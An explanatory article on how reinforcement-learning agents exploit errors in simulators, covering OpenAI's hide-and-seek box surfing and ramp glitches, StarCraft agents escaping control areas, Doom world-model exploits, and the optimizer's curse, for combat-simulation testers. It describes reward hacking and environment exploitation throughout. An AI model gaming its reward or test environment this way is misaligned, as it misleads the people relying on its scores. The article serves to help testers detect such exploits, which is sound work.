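# How reinforcement-learning opponents exploit errors in simulators, and how testers can tell

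## What is a simulator exploit?

In 2019 a team at OpenAI trained software agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter where the hiders had walled themselves in. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) explain in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that this worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground.

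A simulator exploit is a behaviour that succeeds because of something the simulator gets wrong, and that would fail, or lose most of its value, without the error. Exploits matter more when the agent plays the enemy in a military test than when it plays a children's game, because somebody will treat the test result as evidence about a real fight.

### How a simulated enemy learns to fight

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its world, takes an action and receives a number, the reward; over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The product is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. More exactly, in the definition that *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) gives for combat simulations, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Gorton, Strand and Brathen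 (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In symbols:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is a policy, s the state at step t, a the action, R the reward, and γ a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation also depends on a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. In a simulated fight, the simulator's code, including any errors in it, is the transition function.

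An agent learning to fight needs an opponent. In self-play, it fights current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent is always at about its own level. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) introduced self-play gradually. The agents first fought an aircraft that flew to random points, then one that chased them and fired, then themselves, and finally a random mixture of the policies from the self-play stage.

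A learned opponent is a policy trained by reinforcement learning that plays the enemy in a test or exercise. The system under test is the autonomous system that testers are evaluating against that opponent. Current pilot training shows why learned opponents are attractive. Gorton and colleagues report that its simulated enemies act so predictably that instructors have to control many aspects of them by hand. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* reports that reinforcement learning works in small combat scenarios but often performs poorly in larger ones.

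### What a combat simulator can get wrong

A combat simulator combines several pieces of software, and each can have its own errors. The most obvious source of error is the software that moves the vehicles. Of the 24 groups of studies that Gorton and colleagues surveyed, nine kept their aircraft in two dimensions throughout. In a flat simulation, an aircraft cannot dive away from a pursuer or trade height for speed, so a chase that always succeeds there may succeed because the third dimension is missing.

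Separate code determines what happens when two objects touch. The hiders in OpenAI's arena found that a ramp pushed into a corner at just the right angle would pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The story is one of 26 in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), many of them collected from the researchers involved.

Sensor models should give an agent only the information that real instruments could. The simulator for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 2020, gave each agent its opponent's position, velocity and attitude without sensor noise (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*). It also gave each agent the opponent's remaining health, which no radar measures.

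Simulators often reduce weapons and damage to geometry. Selmonaj and colleagues model cannon fire with a weapons engagement zone, a region in front of the aircraft where the simulator counts a target as being hit. The zone reaches 3.5 kilometres and spans 8 degrees, and a target inside it has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at each simulation step. The simulator runs at a hundred steps a second, so the chance of surviving three hundredths of a second is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. No real cannon is that deadly at that range. The zone is also the same for the F-16 and the much older A-4 Skyhawk. Selmonaj and colleagues do not report that any agent took advantage of this, and the simplification may do no harm when comparing training methods.

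Scoring rules turn events into wins and losses. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost all its health, and its opponent won. The rule is a reasonable stand-in for hitting the ground, but a real aircraft at 990 feet can still fly and shoot.

The last source of exploits is the software that connects the agent to the simulator, which designers may not think of as part of the simulated world. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a research benchmark built on a commercial war game, in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments the rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where the learning software controlled them. Control of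 the units then returned to the game's built-in combat program, which was fairly competent and won the fights.

In the formal description above, motion, contact and damage belong to the transition function, and scoring usually feeds the reward. Sensors belong to what specialists call the observation function. The StarCraft hand-over didn't fit any of these parts as the designers had conceived them, and nobody would have found it by checking the game's physics. Researchers also can't easily reuse one another's corrections. Gorton and colleagues found that no simulation system was used in more than three of their 24 groups of studies, and many teams had built their own.

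These are all fidelity artifacts, features of the simulated world that come from errors, omissions or simplifications in the simulator. Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the parts of the real world that matter for its stated use. Every simulator has many artifacts, many of them deliberate, because leaving things out keeps the computation manageable. An artifact leads to an exploit only when some behaviour depends on it.

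To express that dependence as a comparison, let V(π, S) be the success of policy π in simulator S, and let S′ be the same simulator with the one artifact corrected. If V(π, S) is high and V(π, S′) is low, π exploits that artifact. If the two are about equal, π does not depend on it. One learned opponent may therefore need a noiseless sensor feed to win, while another with the same feed would have won with an ordinary radar.

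### Exploit, bad reward or real weakness

A strange win may come from a badly designed reward rather than a faulty simulator. Dharna and colleagues call any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward "reward hacking", and they divide their cases by where the flaw lies. Some agents exploit the reward by staying within the intended mechanics but scoring in ways that defeat the purpose of the score. Others exploit the environment, using a glitch or an omission to bypass the task, even though the reward may be reasonable.

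The StarCraft benchmark had a case of each. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which regrow over time for one faction. Agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot them down again. Regrowing shields are a rule of StarCraft, so the agents would have done the same in a flawless copy of the game. This is reward misspecification, in which the reward encourages something other than what the designer wanted, even in a faithful simulator. By contrast, the agents that ran out of the control area did so to earn a reward for winning, which the designers did want.

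Simulator exploits fall on the environment side of this division, but that side also includes exploits that involve no simulator. In one case, an evolutionary algorithm evolving circuits on real hardware was supposed to produce one that generated a steady signal. Instead, it produced a circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers.

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between simulator exploits and reward problems "necessarily fuzzy", as an early version of hide-and-seek shows. The playing area had no edges, so hiders learned to grab a wall during their head start and run backwards forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the space, which changed the environment, and penalised agents for straying too far outside it, which changed the reward. Because they did both, the repair can't be used to tell whether the environment or the reward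 was at fault. In the StarCraft case, the designers changed the boundary logic. Dharna and colleagues remark that the same behaviour would have counted as a reward problem if the designers had penalised the agents for leaving instead.

A tester can decide whether a behaviour is an exploit by asking what the simulator is supposed to represent. If the arena stands for a walled yard, endless space is a fidelity artifact and running for ever is an exploit. If it stands for open desert, the space is right, running away is a sound way to avoid being found, and a designer who dislikes the result has to rewrite the reward. Military practice already ties accuracy to purpose. The US Department of Defense defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model", as quoted in a report on fidelity by STAT COE, a centre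 for test methods at the US Air Force Institute of Technology.

The opponent may also have found a real weakness in the system under test. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) notes that researchers had been evaluating trained command agents in benign conditions, where all the information reaching the agent is assumed to be correct. The paper exposes such an agent to potentially hostile inputs, again in StarCraft II. Real enemies use jamming and deception. If an opponent beats a command system by feeding it false reports that an enemy could actually plant, it has revealed a weakness that the developers need to fix. If the false reports depend on write access to the simulator's memory, the win is an exploit, even though the score looks the same.

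### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose the system under test is an autonomous aircraft that survives by leaving the enemy's radar coverage. Its opponent reads the aircraft's exact position from the simulator many times a second, even when the aircraft is outside radar coverage. The aircraft keeps losing, and a tester who blames the design rejects one that might have done well against a real radar.

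The opposite error, overrating a system, is harder to notice because testers scrutinise a passed test less than a failed one. Agents that had learned to leave the StarCraft control area had not learned to manoeuvre units or coordinate with one another, which Dharna and colleagues point out is harder than walking off the field. A system that beat those agents would have beaten the game's stock program, and the only learned tactic it faced would have been the walk to the boundary. Its developers would still have believed that it had withstood a learned opponent. More generally, an opponent that can win with a trick has little need to learn anything else, so a system that happens to block the trick looks strong.

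Developers also change their designs in response to what beats them. In hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to stop the box riders by locking every box in place before building their shelter. Teams of one or two often ran out of time to do this, and Baker and colleagues think this is probably why the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence. They used scarce preparation time to counter a threat that exists only under one movement rule. Developers who hardened an aircraft against an impossible enemy would similarly waste weight, money and flight hours.

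The closest parallel outside machine learning is what trainers call negative training. According to the trade publication Defence IQ, this happens when a badly calibrated simulator teaches people habits that do not fit real flight and may leave their performance worse than before. Unlike human trainees, who have at least some sense of what a real aircraft would do, a learned opponent has only the simulator to learn from. The US Department of Defense (DoD) makes the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for how its simulations represent foreign forces and capabilities, but an exploit gives the simulated enemy a capability that no intelligence analyst put there.

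A tester who discards every odd-looking win will lose useful results. Some of these wins expose real weaknesses in the system, which would then go into service unfixed. Others are tactical insights, unfamiliar behaviours that would also work against a real opponent with real equipment. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), a NATO paper, describes learned agents as a possible source of tactics that experienced planners overlook, since most senior planners have had the same schooling and similar careers. Gorton and colleagues also list developing new tactics among the uses of learned air-combat agents. Neither work shows a tactic found this way succeeding in a real engagement, so for now the benefit is a reasonable hope.

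The best-known precedent comes from the board game Go. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, where convention allowed that kind of move only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there with the AlphaGo team, recalled that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and strong players now regard it as reasonable. But Go is completely defined by its rules, so a move that wins on a simulated board also wins on a real one. This isn't true of any combat simulator. A similarly surprising move in a simulated dogfight could come from a real insight into air combat or from a simulated cannon that almost never misses, and testers can't tell which from how strange the move looks.

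## Why does training find a simulator's errors?

A policy's score in a simulator has two parts: the success it would have in the real world, and whatever the simulator adds or takes away by being wrong. If V(π, S) is again the success of policy π in simulator S, and W stands for the real world, then

$$V(\pi, S) = V(\pi, W) + e(\pi)$$

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. The training algorithm receives only the total. One policy may score highly because it fights well and another because of a favourable error, and the algorithm reinforces both in the same way.

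### Why the best score is usually too high

Call the policy with the highest simulated score A, and the policy that would do best in reality B. By definition, A scores at least as well as B in the simulator and no better than B in the real world. Subtracting the second comparison from the first gives

$$e(A) \ge e(B)$$

so the winner in the simulator has an error at least as favourable as that of the best real policy. Suppose also that the simulator is fair on average, meaning that the expected error is zero for any policy chosen before anyone looks at the scores. The expected error of B is then zero, and the expected error of A is zero or more. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out this proof for choices of any kind. It needs no assumption about how training works.

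The name comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a decision analysis paper whose examples include choosing how to develop an oil field. Smith and Winkler considered options that were all worth the same, with an independent, normally distributed error in each estimate. On average, the highest of three estimates was too high by 0.85 standard deviations, and the highest of ten by 1.54.

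The same arithmetic applies to learned opponents. Suppose every candidate policy would truly win 50 per cent of its fights, and the simulator adds an independent error to each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of ten candidates will appear to win about 58 per cent (50 + 1.54 × 5). The largest error averages about 3.24 standard deviations with a thousand candidates and 4.86 with a million, so the best will appear to win about 66 and 74 per cent respectively, even though all the candidates are equally good. Running more simulated fights would not reveal the mistake, because the errors are part of the simulator and not the result of luck in a short series. The policy chosen from a million candidates would win about 74 per cent of its next million simulated fights too.

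Some of these assumptions exaggerate the effect. Equal true strength is the worst case, because no candidate stands out on merit. Smith and Winkler also tried three options spaced evenly apart in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) puts the average overestimate at 0.54 standard deviations when the spacing is one standard deviation, correcting the original paper's 0.22. At a spacing of three, it falls to 0.07. Assuming independent errors is also unrealistic. Successive versions of a policy differ by small adjustments, so the simulator's errors for them are similar, and a million versions are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent draws. If all the errors were identical, choosing the best score would add no bias.

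The bell curve probably understates the danger. Most hide-and-seek policies gain nothing from being able to push without touching the ground, but a policy of riding a box gains a great deal. Suppose one policy in 100,000 triggers a fault that adds 40 points to its score, and the simulator scores the rest correctly. A search through a thousand independent policies has a 1 per cent chance of including one that triggers the fault, and a search through a million is almost certain to include one. A short search could therefore find no errors in a simulator that a long search would exploit heavily.

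Training makes small changes to a policy and keeps those that raise the score. If a small step towards exploiting a fault earns a slightly higher reward, the next change goes further in the same direction. Training can therefore reach behaviour that choosing policies at random would almost never produce.

### Inflated scores and bad choices

In the worked example the choice of policy did no harm, since all the candidates were equally good. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. But when errors differ enough between policies, the decision can be bad as well. For example, one policy might truly win 60 per cent of its fights and have no error, while another truly wins 30 per cent but gains 40 points from a collision fault. The second scores 70 per cent, so training selects it,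 and the testers get an opponent whose true win rate is 30 points lower than that of the one they could have had.

Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, gave the second kind of loss a name in robotics. They define the "simulation optimization bias" of a candidate policy as

$$G(\theta_c) = \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta_c, \xi)\right] \ge 0$$

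Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine a policy, θ_c is the candidate's set, ξ represents physical quantities such as mass and friction, and J is the expected return. The definition subtracts the candidate's performance from the best achievable performance. Muratore and colleagues mention an older name from the optimisation literature, "optimality gap", which describes this lost performance better than "bias" does. If performance is measured in the real world instead of averaged over ξ, the gap is 30 points in the collision example and zero in the example where every policy wins half its fights.

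That average covers only versions of the physics that the researchers consider plausible, which may not include the real world. Within that range, their estimate of the gap shrinks on average as they sample more versions, which is one argument for randomising a simulator during training.

Muratore and colleagues also trained policies in one physics engine to balance a ball on a plate held by a simulated robot arm, then ran them in a second engine that they had matched to the first as closely as they could. The policies did worse in the second engine. A conventional controller, calculated from equations instead of learned from trial runs, did well in both, though the test used the physical values its equations assumed. The experiment used no real robot, but the result suggests that the learned policies had adapted to details of the first engine.

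### How small errors add up

How large can e(π) be if the simulator is nearly right at every step? The standard answer, the simulation lemma, goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version for tasks of fixed length, which first compares whole trajectories and then breaks the difference down step by step. For an engagement of H steps that counts 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, the lemma takes this form:

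$$\left|V(\pi, S) - V(\pi, W)\right| \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, S}\left[D(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

D(s, a) is the total variation distance between the simulated and real probability distributions over what follows action a in state s. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event, such as the aircraft stalling. The average is over the states and actions that occur when π runs in the simulator. Both fights must start in the same way and use the same scoring, and the enemy must follow the same policy in both.

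We can see why the lemma holds by imagining the simulated and real fights running side by side. They stay identical as long as both produce the same next state. At each step they diverge with probability D, after which anything may happen. The two chances of winning therefore differ by at most the chance that the fights have diverged by the end, which is at most the sum of the chances of diverging at each step.

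If D is one in ten thousand at every step and the simulator runs at a hundred steps a second, the chance of winning can be wrong by at most 1 percentage point after one second. After a minute, the sum reaches 60 points. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because the fights can separate only once. The chance that they are still together after 6,000 steps is 0.9999 to the power 6,000, or 55 per cent, so the error can be at most 45 points. After five minutes the limit is 95 points, and the lemma guarantees almost nothing. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a corresponding result for discounted rewards. It shows that the original lemma is too pessimistic when errors are large or future rewards count heavily, but that no linear bound does better when errors are small.

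The total can grow faster when the agent collects rewards throughout the fight, because one early error may alter every later reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound then grows with the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. It also notes that errors in the reward do less damage than errors in the transitions. A transition error that puts an aircraft in the wrong place leaves its position wrong for the rest of the fight, while a wrong reward counts only once.

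The lemma gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error can be smaller because many mistakes cancel out or don't affect who wins. Total variation is also a very strict measure for flight. If the simulator and reality both move an aircraft with no randomness, and the resulting positions differ by a millimetre, D takes its maximum value of 1 even though no pilot would notice. Testers therefore can't use this version of the lemma to certify a flight simulator. The lemma is more useful as a guide to where a simulator has to be accurate, which depends on the average on the right-hand side.

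### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

That average covers the states the policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that weights the simulator's error at each state and action by how often the policy encounters that pair in the simulator, so accuracy elsewhere doesn't affect the bound.

Suppose a simulator is right except in one unusual combination of low speed and steep climb, where its predictions are worthless. In ordinary flying, aircraft spend one step in 10,000 there, so engineers who compare the simulator with records of ordinary flights will find an average D of 0.0001. A policy that spends a fifth of its time in the faulty region has an average D of 0.2, two thousand times as large. If the fault helps the policy win, training will tend to increase the time the policy spends there.

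The model-based survey includes a second version of the lemma with a separate term for this problem, which measures how far the policy under evaluation departs from the policy that collected the data used to build the model. In a combat simulator, the nearest equivalent to that data is a set of validation flights by human pilots, who fly as they were taught. A learned opponent has no such training, and any habit it does not share with the pilots takes it towards conditions the flights did not cover.

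### The monsters that never fired

The clearest measurements of this effect are in *World Models*, where Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom and then ran it in the game itself. The game served as the real world, so they could measure both V(π, S) and V(π, W).

In the scenario Ha and Schmidhuber used, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive games exceeds 750. They first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second, which served as the simulator, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller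 entirely in this simulator. They used an evolutionary method instead of standard reinforcement learning, but it also keeps whatever raises the score.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Doom has no rule that allows either. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the network only approximated the game, and that such policies usually succeed by reaching situations unlike those in the network's training data. The agent also received the network's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

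The network predicts a range of possible next moments and picks one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random this choice is. At a low temperature, the network nearly always picks the most likely outcome. At a high temperature, fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 games of the real Doom. The table gives average survival in time steps, with the variation between games after the ± sign.

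| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on the public leaderboard | not applicable | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents were almost perfect in the model and slightly worse than random movement in the game. Anyone choosing among the five agents by their scores in the model would have picked the one trained at 0.10, which did worst in the real game. This shows that a high simulated score can be a poor guide to real performance, although the comparison differs somewhat from the choice between policies described earlier, because each temperature makes a slightly different simulator.

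At 0.10, the agent needed no trick because the model could no longer generate new fireballs, so the monsters never fired whatever the agent did. In the early experiments, the fault appeared in response to particular movements, so training could select for them. A fault that helps every policy equally gives training nothing to select, but this one also removed any reason to learn to dodge. Similarly, an agent that trained to fly an aircraft against an enemy whose missiles never launched would not learn to evade them.

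More randomness made the faults harder to exploit. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent survived longer in the real game than in the model and beat the best leaderboard score. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the agent learned less, though its results varied less from game to game. Ha and Schmidhuber treat temperature as a setting to tune, trading off realism against exploitability. They could tell which setting worked by testing the agent in the real game, but designers of a simulated enemy rarely have anything comparable to test against.

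*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) offers another response, for simulators used to evaluate or improve policies. It points out that the simulation lemma's dependence on the horizon and the error per step is already tight, so better analysis will not improve the bound. Any improvement must instead come from changing what the simulator learns to get right, and the paper proposes a minimax objective, which trains the simulator for the worst case instead of the average. This approach follows naturally from the Doom results, in which Ha and Schmidhuber's network learned from random play but the agent trained inside it did not play at random.

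Most combat simulators contain equations and rules that people wrote, so their errors will lie wherever the programmers simplified, rather than where a learned model had little data. The Doom scores therefore can't be used to estimate how much worse an air-combat policy would perform in a real aircraft. But the selection effect applies to both kinds of simulator, because it doesn't depend on where the errors came from.

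### What competition adds

When two sides train against each other, the simulator's error depends on both policies. One side gains by creating situations where the error favours it. The other side then has to respond, and any response that works in the simulator earns reward.

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, a sound defence led to an exploit. Seekers had been using ramps to get over walls, so the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena, far from the shelter, and lock them there. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end at that point. But after another long period of training, the seekers began to bring boxes to the locked ramps, use the ramps to climb onto the boxes, and ride them away. They would have had no reason to go there without the hiders' defence. Competition had created a situation that the designers had not foreseen, in which the movement rule mattered.

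The hiders responded to the exploit by locking every box, and they then learned to do this as a team. Baker and colleagues report that teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. They reasonably present this as evidence that the agents had learned to divide labour.

A small invented game shows how this can hurt both sides. An attacker can use a sound tactic or a trick that depends on a simulator fault, and a defender can defend normally or guard against the trick. The table gives the attacker's chance of winning in the simulator.

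| | Normal guard | Guard against the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tactic | 40% | 70% |
| Trick | 90% | 30% |

If both sides learn until neither can gain by changing, the attacker uses the trick in a third of its fights, the defender guards against it in five ninths, and the attacker wins 57 per cent of the time. If the trick in reality wins only 10 per cent of fights, whatever the defender does, a real enemy would always use the sound tactic. It would beat this defender 57 per cent of the time, but would beat a defender that always used the normal guard only 40 per cent of the time. The learned attacker is also a poor substitute for that enemy. It would win only 30 per cent of real fights against the normal guard, because it uses the trick in a third of them.

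Training may never settle into such a neat balance, and the evidence that exploits shape defences in this way comes from a children's game, so applying it to weapons is an inference. Still, the evidence suggests that test designers should consider which side is learning. If the system under test stays fixed, only the opponent can adapt to the fault, but if both train together, the system may also learn a defence that it will carry into service.

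A successful defence can also hide the exploit that caused it. Once the hiders have locked every box, no seeker can ride one, so a recording of the game shows only the hiders using up their preparation time locking boxes that pose no apparent threat.

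## Which errors in movement and collision have agents used to win?

Hide-and-seek is the best-documented case, because OpenAI published the rules, the code for building the arena and statistics from throughout training. Its agents exploited an error in how they moved, at least two in how objects collided, and one at the edge of the arena. Other researchers have reported similar errors in simulations of swimming creatures, aircraft landings, car racing and robot arms. None of these simulators modelled combat, so any conclusion about military simulators is an inference from how the software works.

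### The game and its six stages

Each game put one to three hiders against one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and randomly placed walls. The seekers could not move for the first 96 of the game's 240 time steps, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Baker and colleagues offered no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

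An agent could push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Agents saw anything unobstructed within a 135-degree cone in front of them and had 30 range sensors pointing in all directions. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, simulated movement and collisions.

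Hiders and seekers ran the same policy and learned by self-play. During training, a second neural network estimated each agent's future reward using the state of the whole arena, including parts the agent could not see. When Baker and colleagues restricted this network to the agent's own view, training with the same amount of computation never got past the third of the six stages below. Whether agents reach an exploit can therefore depend on details of the training method that are unrelated to the simulator.

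| Stage | Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 2 | about 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 3 | about 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 4 | about 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| 5 | about 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the shelter |
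| 6 | about 458 million | Hiders lock every box before building |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the fifth stage at almost 390 million games. The counts are approximate. In a separate comparison of training settings, Baker and colleagues report that the fourth stage took 132 million games. Baker told Inverse that the whole experiment took five days, with around 4,000 games running in parallel.

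About 270 million games separate the fourth stage from the fifth, and in that time neither side adopted a new strategy. Anyone who had stopped training at 200 million games would have had a competent seeker that showed no sign of an exploit, even though the arena already contained the error. OpenAI later wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

### How a seeker rides a box

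The OpenAI team called the fifth stage "box surfing". The boxes are too tall to climb, so the seeker has to step onto one from a locked ramp and grab it from above. Grabbing binds the agent to the object, so the two move as one body. When the seeker uses its ordinary movement action, the simulator applies a horizontal force to it, and the box slides across the floor with the seeker on top. The seeker can see over walls as it moves, and it jumps into the shelter when it gets there.

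A person standing on a crate could not do this. The acceleration a of the box and its rider together depends on the forces that reach them from outside:

$$(m_{\text{rider}} + m_{\text{box}})\,a = F_{\text{push}} - F_{\text{friction}}$$

A real rider can push only against the crate, which pushes back equally hard. The two forces cancel, so F_push drops out of the equation and the crate stays where it is. In OpenAI's arena, the simulator pushed the agent without applying an opposite force to the crate. An agent walking on the floor received the same push, but there it was harmless because it stood in for the force of legs pushing against the ground.

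OpenAI attributes surfing to the agents' "actuation mechanism", the rule that turns a chosen action into a force. Dharna and colleagues quote this explanation but describe surfing as a bug in the physics simulator. OpenAI's explanation is better, because MuJoCo moved the box correctly for the force it received. The mistake was applying that force to an agent that was not touching the floor, so a more accurate physics engine would not have prevented surfing. The fix would be to allow the push only when the agent is standing on something fixed. OpenAI left the rule unchanged, which led to the hiders' sixth-stage defence.

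Similar rules are easy to write into a vehicle model. An aircraft simulator that let a policy set the turn rate directly at any airspeed would also supply a force that the real aircraft could not produce.

### Ramps through walls and hiders who never stopped

The hiders who pushed ramps out through the arena wall exploited an error in contact physics. The push was legitimate, but the wall failed to stop the ramp. One plausible reason is that MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and takes several steps to separate overlapping objects, so a ramp wedged into a corner may get far enough into the wall to come out on the other side. Removing the ramps helped the hiders more than locking them did, because no one can use a missing ramp. Removing them would also have stopped the box surfers, who needed a ramp to get onto a box.

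Seekers found a different contact error with the same object. According to OpenAI's descriptions, which the technology site Packt Hub reproduced, seekers could launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues write that the agents were very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment, and they leave ways to prevent this to future research.

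The hiders who ran away for ever behind a shield relied on a floor without an edge, not on an error in movement or contact. According to Packt Hub, hiders learned this "in rare cases", while Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win. Both can be true if hiders learned the trick in only a few training runs but always won with it in those runs. In the published version, an agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives a penalty of 10, ten times the reward for staying hidden.

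A penalty can also fail to close a loophole, as happened in another of OpenAI's games. Hiders had to protect food from seekers, who again could not move during the preparation period but could still be pushed. To the surprise of Baker and colleagues, hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes before play began. The game already penalised hiders for going near the arena wall once preparation was over. When the team removed the penalty, hiders learned the trick with half as much training. When the team applied the penalty throughout the game, hiders took twice as long to learn to trap the seekers, but they still did it by staying in the middle and using a long box to push them into the corner. Fixing the seekers to the floor during preparation would have dealt with the cause.

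As with the arena that had no edge, whether this trick is an exploit depends on what the simulation represents. It is an exploit if the frozen seekers stand for an enemy who has yet to arrive, but not if they stand for one the attackers have caught asleep.

### An exploit that hardly showed in the statistics

During training, Baker and colleagues recorded how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These figures tracked several of the stages well. When the hiders learned to build shelters, they moved and locked far more boxes during preparation, and when the seekers learned to use ramps, ramp movement rose during the main part of the game. Box surfing, however, increased box movement only slightly.

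The statistic was the largest distance that any box had moved, and agents had been moving boxes since the second stage. It did not record who was on top of the box or, as Baker and colleagues point out, which direction the box moved. A log of when agents propelled themselves while off the floor would have revealed surfing at once, but only someone who already suspected the movement rule would have kept one.

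The team also tried simpler arenas, with fewer features varying at random from game to game.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
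| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Fixing the team size and the boxes did not hinder training as long as the walls stayed random. Without walls, training never reached box surfing. In two of the arenas where training stopped after two stages, the hiders used the cruder method of running away with boxes as shields.

Engineers often simplify a simulation to make its behaviour easier to inspect. Here that would have hidden the problem, because the agents could presumably push themselves in mid-air in all seven arenas but learned to benefit from it only in the three most complicated ones. Finding no exploit in a simplified scenario is therefore weak evidence that the full one has none.

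### Errors in the arithmetic of motion

Some exploits depend on how a computer calculates movement. Several of the best examples come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues followed with a sequel. The experiments in the 2018 collection used evolutionary algorithms, which breed new candidates from the highest scorers of each generation.

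In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and rewarded them for swimming. His simulator first used Euler's method, the simplest way to compute motion in steps, which treats speed and force as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulating errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

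The reason that twitching pays can be worked out for a simple case. Take a part that swings to and fro like a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v and a swing rate ω. Nothing drives it, so its energy E should stay constant. Euler's method with a time step Δt gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - \omega^2 x_t\,\Delta t$$

Energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into that expression makes the cross terms cancel and leaves

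$$E_{t+1} = (1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)\,E_t$$

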